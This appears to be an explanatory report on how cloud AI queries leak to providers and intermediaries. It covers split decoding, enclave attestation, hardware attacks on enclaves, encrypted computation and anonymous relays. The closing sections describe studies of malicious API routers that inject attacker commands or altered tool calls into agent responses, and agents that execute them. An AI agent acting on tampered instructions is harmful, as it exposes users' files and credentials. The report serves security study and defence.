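The method also limits which models people can use. The user has to fine-tune an open model and upload a private copy of the altered weights for the provider to run. A company that keeps its best model secret couldn't offer this, and a provider would need a separate copy of the model for every key. These conditions seem reasonable for a hospital that already runs an open model on rented servers.

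### What joint decoding reveals

In joint decoding, the provider sees only the small model's probabilities or the chosen tokens, depending on where the system mixes the two models' predictions. It does not receive the private text or its activations.

To study this arrangement, Zhang and colleagues built DecodeLeak, a test with 1,000 medical and 1,000 general multiple-choice questions. Each question and its answer options are public, but a supporting passage is private. They marked the parts of each passage needed to answer the question, which they call private evidence. They ran Qwen2.5-72B in the cloud and Qwen2.5-1.5B on the device. On the medical questions, the two models together were right 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the better of the two alone.

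DecodeLeak collects the 100 most likely tokens at each step of the answer and measures how much of the private evidence appears among them. When the mixing happens in the cloud, these tokens come from the small model's uploaded probabilities. When it happens on the device, they come from the large model's own predictions, which the private text influences through the words already chosen. DecodeLeak then uses the large model to try to reconstruct the private passage from the public question and the collected tokens.

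| Measure | Mixing in the cloud | Mixing on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence exposed, 200 examples | About 60% | About 50% |
| Private evidence exposed, all medical questions | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Words of the private passage reconstructed, medical | 41.1% | 39.2% |

With a pair of Llama models, exposure on the medical questions was higher, at 68.5% and 58.8%.

### How much the provider could have guessed

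These figures don't separate what the private text revealed from what the provider could have guessed from the question. In one example, the public question is which drug would improve a man's overall survival, and the correct option is spironolactone, a heart failure drug. The private passage describes him as 70 years old with severe congestive heart failure. A provider with a good medical model might guess heart failure from the answer options alone. The marked evidence also includes words such as "office" and "treatment", which are common in exam questions of this kind.

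The collected lists are also long. Each step lists 100 tokens, which Zhang and colleagues point out is less than 0.1% of the vocabulary, but an answer can have up to 256 steps, so the lists can hold up to 25,600 entries. Many will be repeats, but a large set of medical words will contain some of the evidence by chance. In the tramadol example, the large model would probably list citalopram among other common antidepressants without any help from the device.

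Zhang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to run the large model on the public question alone, collect its predictions in the same way, and see how much of the evidence appears. They chose questions that can't be answered without the private text, but individual words in that text may still be easy to guess.

Another of their results suggests that guesswork may account for more than half of the 43% exposure with mixing on the device. When they made the device strongly avoid tokens that the private text favoured, accuracy on the medical questions fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Yet 26% of the evidence still appeared in the large model's predictions. This isn't a clean comparison, because the private text still affected which tokens the device chose.

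### What CoVEIL removes

Zhang and colleagues' defence, CoVEIL, controls what the device reveals at each step. When the mixing happens in the cloud, the device uploads the small model's probability for a token only if that helps the answer more than it hurts privacy. They report that this cut the exposure of private evidence by 75.7% on the medical questions and 87.2% on the general ones, while lowering accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

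The rule is simpler than it sounds. CoVEIL calculates a score for each of the N most likely tokens and uploads a token's probability only if its score is negative:

score(i) = −(1 − α) · p_small(i) · (top(i) − 1/N) + λ · |p_small(i) − p_large(i)|

Here α is the large model's weight in the mixture, λ sets the importance of privacy, and top(i) is 1 for the token that would be chosen anyway and 0 for every other token. When top(i) is 0, neither part of the score can be negative, so the device uploads at most one probability per step. With λ set to zero, which removes the privacy penalty, exposure on the medical questions fell from 56.6% to 13.7%. This 75.7% reduction came entirely from sending one probability instead of a full list.

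The 13.7% also leaves out what the provider can learn from the answer itself. When the mixing happens in the cloud, the provider still knows every token in the answer and can feed those tokens to its own model to collect the predictions, exactly as DecodeLeak does when the mixing happens on the device. CoVEIL is designed to leave the chosen tokens mostly unchanged, so this should still expose roughly 43% of the evidence, including whatever the provider could have guessed. The reported cut applies to the uploaded probabilities, and the total leak is probably much larger than 13.7%.

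When the mixing happens on the device, CoVEIL has to change the answer itself. It picks the token with the lowest value of

(p_mixed of the top token − p_mixed(i)) + λ · (p_small(i) − p_large(i))

Suppose α is 0.3, as in the experiments. The small model gives "serotonin" a probability of 0.6 and the large model gives it 0.1, so its mixed probability is 0.45. The small model gives "interact" 0.2 and the large model gives it 0.3, so its mixed probability is 0.23. With λ = 0.3, "serotonin" scores 0.15 and "interact" scores 0.19, so the device keeps "serotonin", which has the lower score. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.5 and 0.12, so the device switches to "interact".

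CoVEIL avoids the tokens that the private text makes more likely, and these are often the ones that make the answer correct. At λ = 1, exposure on the medical questions fell only from 43.0% to 40.4%, while accuracy dropped from 59.3% to 56.3%. Reducing exposure to about 33% lowered accuracy to 41%, below the 45% that one of the models achieved alone.

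## Enclaves, encrypted computation and anonymous relays as protection from the provider

Splitting a model between the device and the cloud hides little from a provider that has a copy of the device's layers. Other approaches leave the whole model in the cloud and try to stop its operator from reading the query or learning who sent it. An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of the server that decrypts the query and is designed to keep the operator from seeing it. With encrypted computation, the server runs the model without decrypting the query. An anonymous relay lets the provider read the text but hides the sender's address and account.

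Apple, Google and Meta use enclaves for consumer AI features. These systems make it much harder for a provider to read queries routinely. But researchers keep finding cheap ways to break the hardware, and the company that houses the servers has the easiest access to them. Encrypted computation doesn't depend on trusted hardware, but it takes far more computing power.

### From measurement to decryption

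On current servers, an enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can start and stop the enclave but can't normally read its memory. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how a phone connects to such a machine. When the machine starts, a security processor inside the AMD chip calculates the measurement, which is a hash of the firmware, the operating system's core and the startup files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The startup files contain the hash of the next layer of software, which checks the programs that will handle queries. If the machine uses an NVIDIA graphics processor to run the model, it also checks a signed report from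 that processor and shuts down if the report is wrong.

Attestation happens when the phone connects. The phone sends a nonce, a random number for this connection only. Software in the enclave creates a new public key and a matching private key, then asks the security processor to sign a report. In simplified form, the report is

report = Sign_chip(measurement, firmware versions, hash(public key), hash(nonce, other evidence))

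Each chip has its own signing key, which AMD certifies. The private key for the connection stays inside the enclave. After checking the report, the phone agrees on a session key with the enclave and uses it to encrypt the query. The enclave decrypts the query, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

Some systems add a key-release step, in which a separate service gives a secret key only to machines that have passed attestation. The device then checks that the server has this key. This makes servers easier to replace, but the device has to trust whoever runs the key service.

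The device's checks matter as much as the hardware. The table lists the main ones in Meta's system.

| The phone checks that | Without this check |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to AMD's root key, which is stored in the app | Anyone could write a convincing report |
| The firmware is recent enough | The provider could use a version with known flaws |
| The nonce is the one the phone sent | The provider could reuse an old report |
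| The report contains the hash of this connection's public key | The report could come from one machine and the key from another |
| The software is in a public log, and has not expired or been revoked | The provider could run a program that nobody outside has seen |

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. A program that saved every query to a disk would still have a valid measurement, so someone has to inspect the software. Cloudflare keeps the log for Meta. Meta makes the programs available to eligible researchers but keeps the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model) private.

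Attestation checks also establish more about a machine's software than about its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting a connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. SC Media lists WhatsApp's system among those affected. A nonce doesn't solve this, because the attacker can forward a fresh report.

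### What Apple, Google and Meta have deployed

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its devices, and ran it only on its own chips. In *Private Cloud Compute*, its description of the system, Apple promises that the system will use personal data only to answer the request, keep none of it afterwards, and never make it available to Apple staff.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding tasks would also run on Google Cloud, on NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only programs Apple has approved. Apple planned to publish all the programs, but the protections were to arrive gradually during a summer preview, so the announcement doesn't establish that every protection was in place from the start.

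Apple adds two safeguards against compromised hardware. It keeps a permanent ledger of the Google Cloud machines in the system, and for components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's attestation key isn't enough to pass the check. The announcement doesn't identify the vendors for each component. If one of them is Google, through its Titan security chip, requiring two vendors adds less protection against Google, which also houses the machines.

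Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system for running Gemini models on queries from phones. The device connects to a frontend server in an AMD enclave, and the frontend passes the query to model servers on Google's own AI chips. Google calls these chips a "hardened" platform with protections comparable to a typical enclave's. The device checks the frontend, and the frontend and the other servers check one another using Google's internal key service. A user must therefore trust Google's hardware and key service to protect the query from Google.

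Google publishes hashes of the programs before they handle traffic. A hash lets outsiders detect that a program has changed, but they need the program itself to find out how. In November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the design and selected components that Google hired the security company to carry out. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the reviewers found three problems in the attestation mechanism and a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under some conditions. Google rated the timing leak low risk because so many people use the system at once.

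Meta's system, which handles WhatsApp features such as message summaries and writing suggestions, gives outsiders more to check. Users can export a report of what their phone sent and which software received it. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes a private chatbot mode built on the system. The servers keep no conversations, so the phone resends the earlier messages with every new question.

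An outside audit of this system, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. One was that a phone couldn't be sure an attestation report was new. Meta's current design includes the phone's nonce in every report, which addresses replayed reports.

Queries can also leave Meta's enclave in readable form. The model can write a web search to get current information, which the enclave sends unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, and they pass it to a search company. For the tramadol question, the search might be "tramadol citalopram interaction". Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each prompt to five searches, and doesn't attach the user's identity. But a single search could still hold the whole Okafor query, which is 80 characters long.

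The contents of the search depend on the model and its system prompt, the two parts that outside researchers can't inspect. A badly written system prompt could lead the model to include the doctor's name in a search without any change to the published code. Users can see each search afterwards, and they can turn web search off, which is safer for a medical question.

### Physical attacks on enclave hardware

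Older enclaves protected a small amount of memory with strong checks against tampering. Cloud servers need to protect much more memory, so chip makers dropped some of these checks. On the affected servers, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted data, and the processor can't distinguish current encrypted data from an old copy.

The recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The attacker needs access to the inside of the server and control of its host software. Battering RAM, from October 2025, uses an interposer that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities behind it. The interposer redirects memory addresses on older servers with DDR4 memory. According to Keysight (2025), the researchers replayed encrypted data from a victim's enclave into one they controlled, which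 then decrypted it. They also replayed the measurement of a legitimate virtual machine while starting a malicious one, and the AMD processor attested the malicious machine as genuine.

The WireTap attack, also on DDR4 servers, only observed memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how the researchers built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to the data behind them. The same group then extended this method to servers with newer DDR5 memory.

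In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the DDR5 version from second-hand equipment for under $1,000. They watched an Intel enclave sign a single report. The signing program looks up values in a table, and because the encryption is deterministic, they could recognise which entries it used and recover the signing key piece by piece.

An attacker with such a key can sign a false report on any computer. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They also borrowed an NVIDIA attestation from another computer, and passed both checks while running a language-model application with no enclave protection. One compromised machine can therefore undermine trust in others, unless the device also restricts which chips it accepts.

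In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 of parts. It drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor continues to use the old data. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, it doesn't slow the memory down, which makes it harder to notice. Installing it takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

On Intel TDX, the attacker fills some memory with chosen data, then has Intel's trusted firmware turn that memory into a new page table, the list that controls which memory a virtual machine can reach. The firmware first issues writes to clear the memory, but the interposer drops them. The page table therefore keeps the attacker's entries, which let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any memory on the server.

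De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to corrupt the settings of a victim's machine, and each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on its debug mode. Once debug mode was on, the host could copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original settings, leaving no sign in the attestation. They also replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. A provider could use this second attack to run a program that records every query, while each phone that connected received the measurement of the approved program. A stronger Intel setting blocks the debug attack but not the false measurement.

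| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read enclave data on Intel SGX; forge attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Steal Intel attestation keys; steal other keys from AMD enclaves |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | Read enclave memory and forge attestation on Intel TDX; interfere with AMD SEV-SNP |

Chip makers mostly say these attacks are outside the scope of their products. Intel said that TEE.fail didn't change its position on physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no mitigations for an attack reported by members of the Battering RAM team. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software or firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM.

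The chip makers' position makes sense for protecting a company's data from hackers and other customers of a well-guarded data centre, but it fits less well with a promise to protect users from the company that guards the data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and court orders as ways an attacker could get access. A government that can force a provider to hand over logs might also be able to force it to install a $159 device.

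Chuang and colleagues suggest that devices accept only specific processors in secure locations. Apple's hardware ledger does something similar, and Meta's log includes the identities of approved chips. Such restrictions stop an outsider from using a key stolen from a server outside those locations. They protect much less against the provider, because the approved processors are in the provider's own buildings or its partner's.

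Even so, a provider that wanted to read many users' queries this way would have to tamper with many servers, keep its technicians quiet and risk discovery, which is much harder than reading an ordinary database. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, takes a similar view in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), which describes the technology as vulnerable and lacking security certifications, but still a significant extra layer of defence.

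### Attacks from the host's software

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts from Intel TDX enclaves without physically opening the server, using only the software that a cloud host already controls.

The leak comes from the tokenizer, which looks up each piece of text in a table to find its number, and the entries for different tokens are in different parts of memory. The host temporarily blocks the enclave's access to pages of memory and records which page the enclave tries to use next. It then uses the timing of the processor's caches, or a related signal, to find which 64-byte section the tokenizer read. The layout of the table is public, so the host can work out the sequence of tokens from the sequence of locations without decrypting anything.

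Prompts reconstructed from a single run were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Protecting the GPU wouldn't help, because tokenization usually happens on the CPU before the model starts.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the enclave can prevent this kind of attack. Hornetz and colleagues agree that this is possible for tokenization, and they built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for any text. It handled Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with an acceptable delay. Other parts of the program would need similar treatment wherever their memory accesses depend on the query.

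The researchers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. In addition to using an enclave, Apple's design for Google Cloud guards against attacks of this kind by requiring Apple devices to verify the host's software and letting outsiders inspect it. A hypervisor modified to spy on the tokenizer should therefore fail the check.

Researchers have also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP. *Mior* (2026) is a software-only attack that interferes with the chip's startup. When the security processor sets up a table that protects the enclaves' memory, the host redirects the processor's reads and writes to another device, so the setup appears to succeed but the real table stays uninitialised. The host can then read and change an enclave's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* extracts data from SEV-SNP machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

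Meta says in its threat model that defeating its attestation would require collusion with hardware vendors, which it considers out of scope. That assumption is too strong, because *Mior* shows that attestation can be forged on the same AMD technology without the vendor's help. But software attacks are easier to fix than physical ones if the chip maker can release new firmware. A phone that checks firmware versions can then refuse machines that haven't installed the update.

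Even if the enclave is unbroken, the provider can measure the size and timing of every encrypted message in and out. It therefore has at least as much information as a network observer, and streamed answers are vulnerable to the packet-length attacks described earlier. Traffic inside the data centre can also leak information. If a safety classifier's result determines which model receives a query, the query's route reveals something about its content. Meta says it hides the size of the traffic between its main service and its classifiers for this reason.

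### Running a model on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware with the query. The device encrypts the query, the provider computes on the encrypted data, and the device decrypts the result. The provider never has the decryption key.

A toy example shows how this is possible. Let the device's secret key be s = 77. To encrypt a number m, the device picks a random number a and a small error e, and sends the pair

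(a, b), where b = a·s + 1,000·m + e

With a = 123 and e = 3, the number 2 becomes (123, 11,474). With a = 456 and e = −1, the number 5 becomes (456, 40,111). Suppose the server has to calculate 3 × 2 + 4 × 5, where 3 and 4 are weights in its model. It multiplies each pair by its weight and adds the results, which gives (2,193, 194,866). The device subtracts 2,193 × 77 from the second number and gets 26,005. It then divides by 1,000 and rounds to get the right answer, 26.

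This toy version is easy to break because anyone could try every possible value of s. Real systems use a long list of secret numbers and do the arithmetic within a fixed range, so results wrap around. The errors then make the key very hard to work out.

The errors also make the method slow. In the example, the errors of 3 and −1 have become 5. If the total error passes 500, rounding gives the wrong answer. Layers of a language model add up thousands of products. The attention step, which relates each token to the others, also multiplies encrypted numbers by each other, which makes the errors grow much faster. The server can reduce them by bootstrapping, which in effect decrypts and re-encrypts the number without revealing it, but this takes a lot of computation.

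Language models also use functions that aren't made of additions and multiplications, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, so the server has to approximate these with polynomials. A more accurate polynomial usually needs more multiplications, and so more bootstrapping.

The provider can't read the answer either, so it can't tell when the answer is finished. In the simplest solution, the device decrypts the scores for each new token, chooses a token, encrypts it and sends it back. This takes a round trip for every token, so both the provider and a network observer can count the tokens in the answer. The encrypted messages can all have the same size, which hides the length of each token. The device could hide the count by continuing to a fixed length, but the provider would then have to run the slow computation on tokens nobody needs.

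### Dividing the computation between companies

Secure multi-party computation spreads the work over two or more servers, none of which has the query. In the simplest form, the device splits every number into random shares that add up to the original. For example, it could split 6 into 19 and −13 and send each share to a different company. Real systems wrap the shares around within a fixed range, so one share alone reveals nothing.

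Addition is easy, because each server can add its own shares. Multiplication is harder. Suppose the servers have shares of x and y and want shares of x·y. They also need shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product, w, prepared in advance. They reveal two differences to each other:

d = x − u and f = y − v

x·y = w + d·v + f·u + d·f

With x = 6, y = 4, u = 10 and v = 3, the servers reveal d = −4 and f = 1, and the formula gives 30 − 12 + 10 − 4 = 24. The servers learn nothing about x or y from these differences, because u and v are random and the servers use them only once.

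Most of the overhead comes from communication between the servers. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. If each server sent two 8-byte numbers for every multiplication, it would send 128 gigabytes per token. Real protocols avoid most of this traffic by handling whole matrices at once and masking the fixed weights only once. Much of the remaining traffic comes from comparisons, exponentials and other steps that don't reduce to a few multiplications.

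These steps also have to happen in order. If a token needed 1,000 exchanges and each took 20 milliseconds, the servers would spend 20 seconds per token waiting for messages. Putting the servers in the same building would cut the wait, but the privacy guarantee depends on the companies not combining their shares, and one building gives a single operator or court easier access to both.

An observer near the device sees it upload the shares and receive the answer. An observer between the servers sees heavy traffic, whose volume depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens. As with homomorphic encryption, the content of the answer need not affect the size of the messages, an advantage over ordinary streaming. Neither method hides when the user sent the query.

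### Separating the user from the query

An anonymous relay is meant to keep any single company from knowing both who sent a query and what it says, though whoever answers the query can still read it. The usual protocol is Oblivious HTTP. The device encrypts its request with the public key of the provider's gateway, then sends it to a relay run by another company. The relay can see the device's network address but can't read the request. It removes the address and forwards the request to the gateway, which can decrypt it but sees only the relay's address.

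The provider still needs to know that the request comes from a legitimate customer. An ordinary login would reveal the account, so the device uses an anonymous token instead. One way to make such a token is a blind signature, for which the provider has a public number N, a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. The device creates a random token with hash h, picks another random number r, and sends

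B = h · rᵉ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The provider checks the account and returns Bᵈ mod N, which equals hᵈ · r. The device divides by r and gets hᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the provider has never seen.

With unrealistically small numbers, let N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If h = 5 and r = 2, the provider receives B = 7 and returns 28. Dividing by 2 gives the signature 14, which anyone can verify by checking that 14³ mod 33 = 5. The provider can't connect the token to the account, because every possible token is consistent with B = 7 for some value of r. For example, h = 13 and r = 4 also give B = 7.

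Google and Meta both combine their enclaves with relays and anonymous tokens. The content delivery company Fastly runs Meta's relay, and Meta's gateway removes only the outer layer of encryption, leaving the query encrypted for the enclave. This arrangement makes it harder for an attacker who has compromised one server to target a particular user by steering them to it.

But it doesn't protect everyone from a compromised server. Suppose an attacker controls one server in 1,000 and each session goes to a random one. The chance that at least one of a user's 100 sessions reaches the compromised server is

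1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The attacker can't choose the victim, but it collects about one in 1,000 sessions across all users. Meta also allows some features to connect directly to the server after the relay has helped to select it. Meta may then see the user's network address, though the enclave still protects the content.

### Collusion, keys and revealing text

If the relay and the provider share their records, most of the anonymity disappears. The relay's records contain the address, size and time of each request, which can be matched to the contents of a request of nearly the same size that the provider received a moment later. If the relay forwards 1,000 requests a second and its delay is predictable to within 10 milliseconds, each request at the gateway has about ten possible senders, and its size will often narrow these down to one. A network observer who can watch both sides of the relay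 can match requests in the same way without help from either operator.

Blind signatures prevent a direct match between the token and the account, but they don't hide the time and size of the request. Companies can reduce the risk by padding requests and delaying them in batches, though this adds data and delay, as it does for other traffic. They can also choose relays in a different country from the provider, so that one court order can't easily cover both.

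A dishonest provider may be able to identify users without the relay's cooperation. If it gave every user a different public key, the key used for a request would reveal who sent it. Trail of Bits found that key changes could expose users of Meta's system in this way, both in the relay protocol and in the tokens. Meta now has Fastly distribute the keys, so Meta can't easily give a particular person a special one. But Fastly also runs the relay, so one company is responsible for both safeguards.

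A network observer near the user sees a connection to the relay instead of the provider. This may hide which service the user is contacting if the relay serves many of them. The observer can still see the size and timing of the packets, which can reveal the topic when the answer is streamed.

When there is no enclave behind the relay, the biggest weakness is the text of the query, which the provider can still read. A midwife in Millbrook who mentions her job and town in her first message would be identifiable from it, even though the provider sees neither her IP address nor her account.

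Long conversations make this worse. A follow-up such as "What if I take half the dose?" makes sense only with the earlier messages, so the device has to send them again or give the provider a way to find them. Either way, the provider can link all the messages in the conversation. An assistant that stores information about the user between conversations would let the provider link those conversations too.

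Relays therefore work best with short, unrelated questions, and with a rewriter on the device that removes names and unnecessary details. The relay helps hide the account, which the rewriter can't do, and the rewriter limits what the text reveals, since the relay doesn't hide it. An enclave also protects the text, as long as its hardware isn't compromised and its software doesn't send the text elsewhere.

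### Trust, cost and readiness

The table compares the methods for queries that the device sends without rewriting. With every method, a network observer can see the size and timing of traffic unless the sender disguises them.

| Method | What the user has to trust | What the provider still learns | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chip makers, the people with access to the servers, and whoever inspects the software | Size and timing of traffic; anything the software sends out, such as web searches | Special hardware, frequent updates and public inspection of software | In use by Apple, Google and Meta |
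| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption and the software on the device | That a request took place, and often the number of tokens | Very heavy computation | Not how these companies protect their large models |
| Multi-party computation | That the companies running the servers do not combine their shares | Much the same as with homomorphic encryption | Heavy traffic and many exchanges between servers | Not how these companies protect their large models |
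| Relay with anonymous tokens | That the relay and the provider do not share records | The full text, but not directly the address or account | An extra company and a small delay | In use by Google and Meta, together with enclaves |

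## What an intermediary can read and change

Unlike an anonymous relay, a router can read everything it forwards, because the user's encrypted connection ends there. Its operator can copy prompts, files and passwords, or change the answers on their way back to the user. Researchers who tested 428 routers in 2026 found nine that inserted malicious code into answers and 17 that used credentials the researchers had planted. In other experiments, AI agents usually acted on altered answers, and most checks on the user's side failed to detect the change.

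Copying is even harder to detect, because it leaves no trace on the user's device. This also applies to a translation agent on another company's server, which receives the query before anyone has removed the names.

### Why a router can read everything

To use a router, the user enters its web address and a key from its operator in an app's settings. According to Xie and colleagues, the router decrypts each request, picks one of the operator's accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and sends the request on over a second encrypted connection. The answer returns by the same route.

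The router needs only the model's name to choose a provider and the number of tokens to calculate the bill, but apps normally send the model's name and the text together in one message that the router can read.

The provider sees the router's address and account instead of the user's, but the router's operator can know both who the user is and what they asked.

Rewriting the query on the device would keep Dr Okafor's name from the operator too. It helps less with coding agents, which send files, command output and sometimes the passwords a program uses to reach other services.

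### Reading and tampering harm privacy differently

A router that reads traffic without changing it can expose what the device sent. Its operator can store the data, sell it or lose it in a breach, and the user still gets the provider's unaltered answer.

A router that tampers with a model's responses can also expose files that the user has deliberately kept off the cloud. An agent's model requests actions through tool calls, which are structured instructions to run a command, open a file or change code. If the router alters a tool call, the agent may read private files on the device and send them to a stranger.

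If someone only chats with an assistant, the router has no agent to misdirect, but it could still alter an answer to include a request for more information. After a question about tramadol, "Which clinic prescribed the citalopram, and what is your date of birth?" would look fairly reasonable. The router could also alter the query so that the model generates such a request. Experiments so far have concentrated on agents, so there is little evidence on how often people would reply.

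### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to the paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and found the free ones in public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a malicious command can do. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and carried out every action in the answers it received, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. A second agent reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it substituted an attacker-controlled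 command or piece of software.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into answers | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behaviour except under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows come from decoys, also called canaries. A decoy credential is a key to an account that the researchers own and nobody else has reason to use. The researchers sent such keys through the routers in ordinary traffic and monitored the accounts. If someone uses a key after it has passed through a router, it must have leaked at that router or further along the route. The wallet held less than $50.

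A decoy key reveals a router only when someone tries to use the key, so this method would miss a router that stored every prompt but never tried the keys. The count of 17 is therefore a minimum for the number of routers that collected credentials. The method also would not detect a router that sold other private information, such as the fact that a particular person takes citalopram, because nobody has to log in to an account to exploit it.

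*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, by Fu, Li and colleagues, says the same study found 18 routers that abused credentials. The abstract by Liu and colleagues counts 17 that abused cloud credentials and separately lists one that emptied a wallet, so 18 is probably the sum.

### What the sample can and cannot show

The sample represents the cheap end of the market, mostly in Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Most of the free routers are based on two open-source templates, sub2api and New API. The researchers did not test company gateways, invitation-only services or well-known routers such as OpenRouter, so the percentages don't cover those.

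The paid sample is also small. One of the 28 paid routers was malicious (3.6%), but in a random sample that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. No paid router used the cloud credentials, but if paid routers did so as often as the free ones (17 in 400), a sample of 28 would still contain no case about 30% of the time. The study therefore gives little evidence that paying for a router makes it safer.

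Finding no tampering when testing a single router is also weak evidence that the router is safe. If a router tampered with one session in 1,000 at random, a test of 100 sessions would miss it about 90% of the time. A router that targeted particular users might never tamper with a test account. Two of the nine malicious routers behaved selectively, and the researchers acknowledge that others may have had trigger conditions that their tests never met.

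### Queries that end up on a stranger's server

A router run by an honest operator may still forward queries to one run by a dishonest operator. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that one request can pass through several routers, each of which can read it. A developer might buy access from a small reseller, which buys from a wholesaler, which uses a large public router, but the developer's app contains only the reseller's address.

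To test how easily traffic drifts in this way, Liu and colleagues set up deliberately insecure routers on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. According to Crosley, strangers made more than 40,000 attempts to get in, and some then used the decoy routers to carry other people's traffic. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens. This traffic included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, from 398 projects or computers, and contained 99 credentials.

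In 401 of the 440 sessions, the agent could run commands without asking the user first. A malicious operator in the researchers' position could probably have taken control of many of the computers running those sessions. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers, but the users could not have known that their code and prompts had reached a research server.

In a second test, the researchers leaked one of their OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used it to process 100 million tokens. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, someone else or a longer chain of resellers had used it.

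Part of this market depends on hiding where the access comes from. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers that offer large discounts. Some exploit free trials or stolen credit cards, and others send their customers' requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, so a question about tramadol could end up in an online shop's chat logs. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that middlemen also distil models, which means training a new model on another model's answers. A middleman who used customers' traffic for this would have to keep at least the answers, and probably the questions.

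### What agents do with altered answers

The router survey counted routers that tampered but didn't measure how the tampering affected a user's work. Two later experiments measured this effect with routers that the researchers ran themselves.

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the New API software and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their router changed only the part of the model's answer that determines what the agent does. In the first test, agents fixed bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. Public tests checked whether each fix worked, and a hidden test checked whether it was secure.

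When the router tampered, 69.0% of the fixes failed the hidden security test, compared with 10.5% when it did not. The paper describes the altered fixes as failing this test while still passing the public tests, but only 51.7% of them passed the public tests, so the share that did both must be between 21% and 52%. The evidence is clearer for APPS, a set of shorter programming problems. Among the altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness, while none of the unaltered solutions did.

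Insecure code can expose the data of everyone who later uses the software. Luo and colleagues also tested agents on simulated banking, office and travel tasks, where a wrong action can disclose information immediately. The router caused the agents to carry out the attacker's action 72.5% of the time, and about half of the users' own tasks still succeeded.

Content filters missed most of the altered code. The best one flagged 30% of the altered APPS answers and 9% of the altered Django fixes, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones. Such filters look for suspicious text, and the altered code looked ordinary.

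Luo and colleagues' results show that later analysis can sometimes detect altered answers, although they conclude that it can't distinguish them from genuine ones. A statistical comparison with the model's normal output flagged 54.2% of the runs in which the router had disguised its changes, at a threshold that should flag about 5% of honest runs. A user would need a trusted source of the model's answers to make that comparison.

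The Django result comes from only 12 bugs, which the researchers chose because a suitable weakness could be added to each. The main rates come from single runs. The researchers did not study passive reading, since checking that an answer is genuine does not stop a router from copying it.

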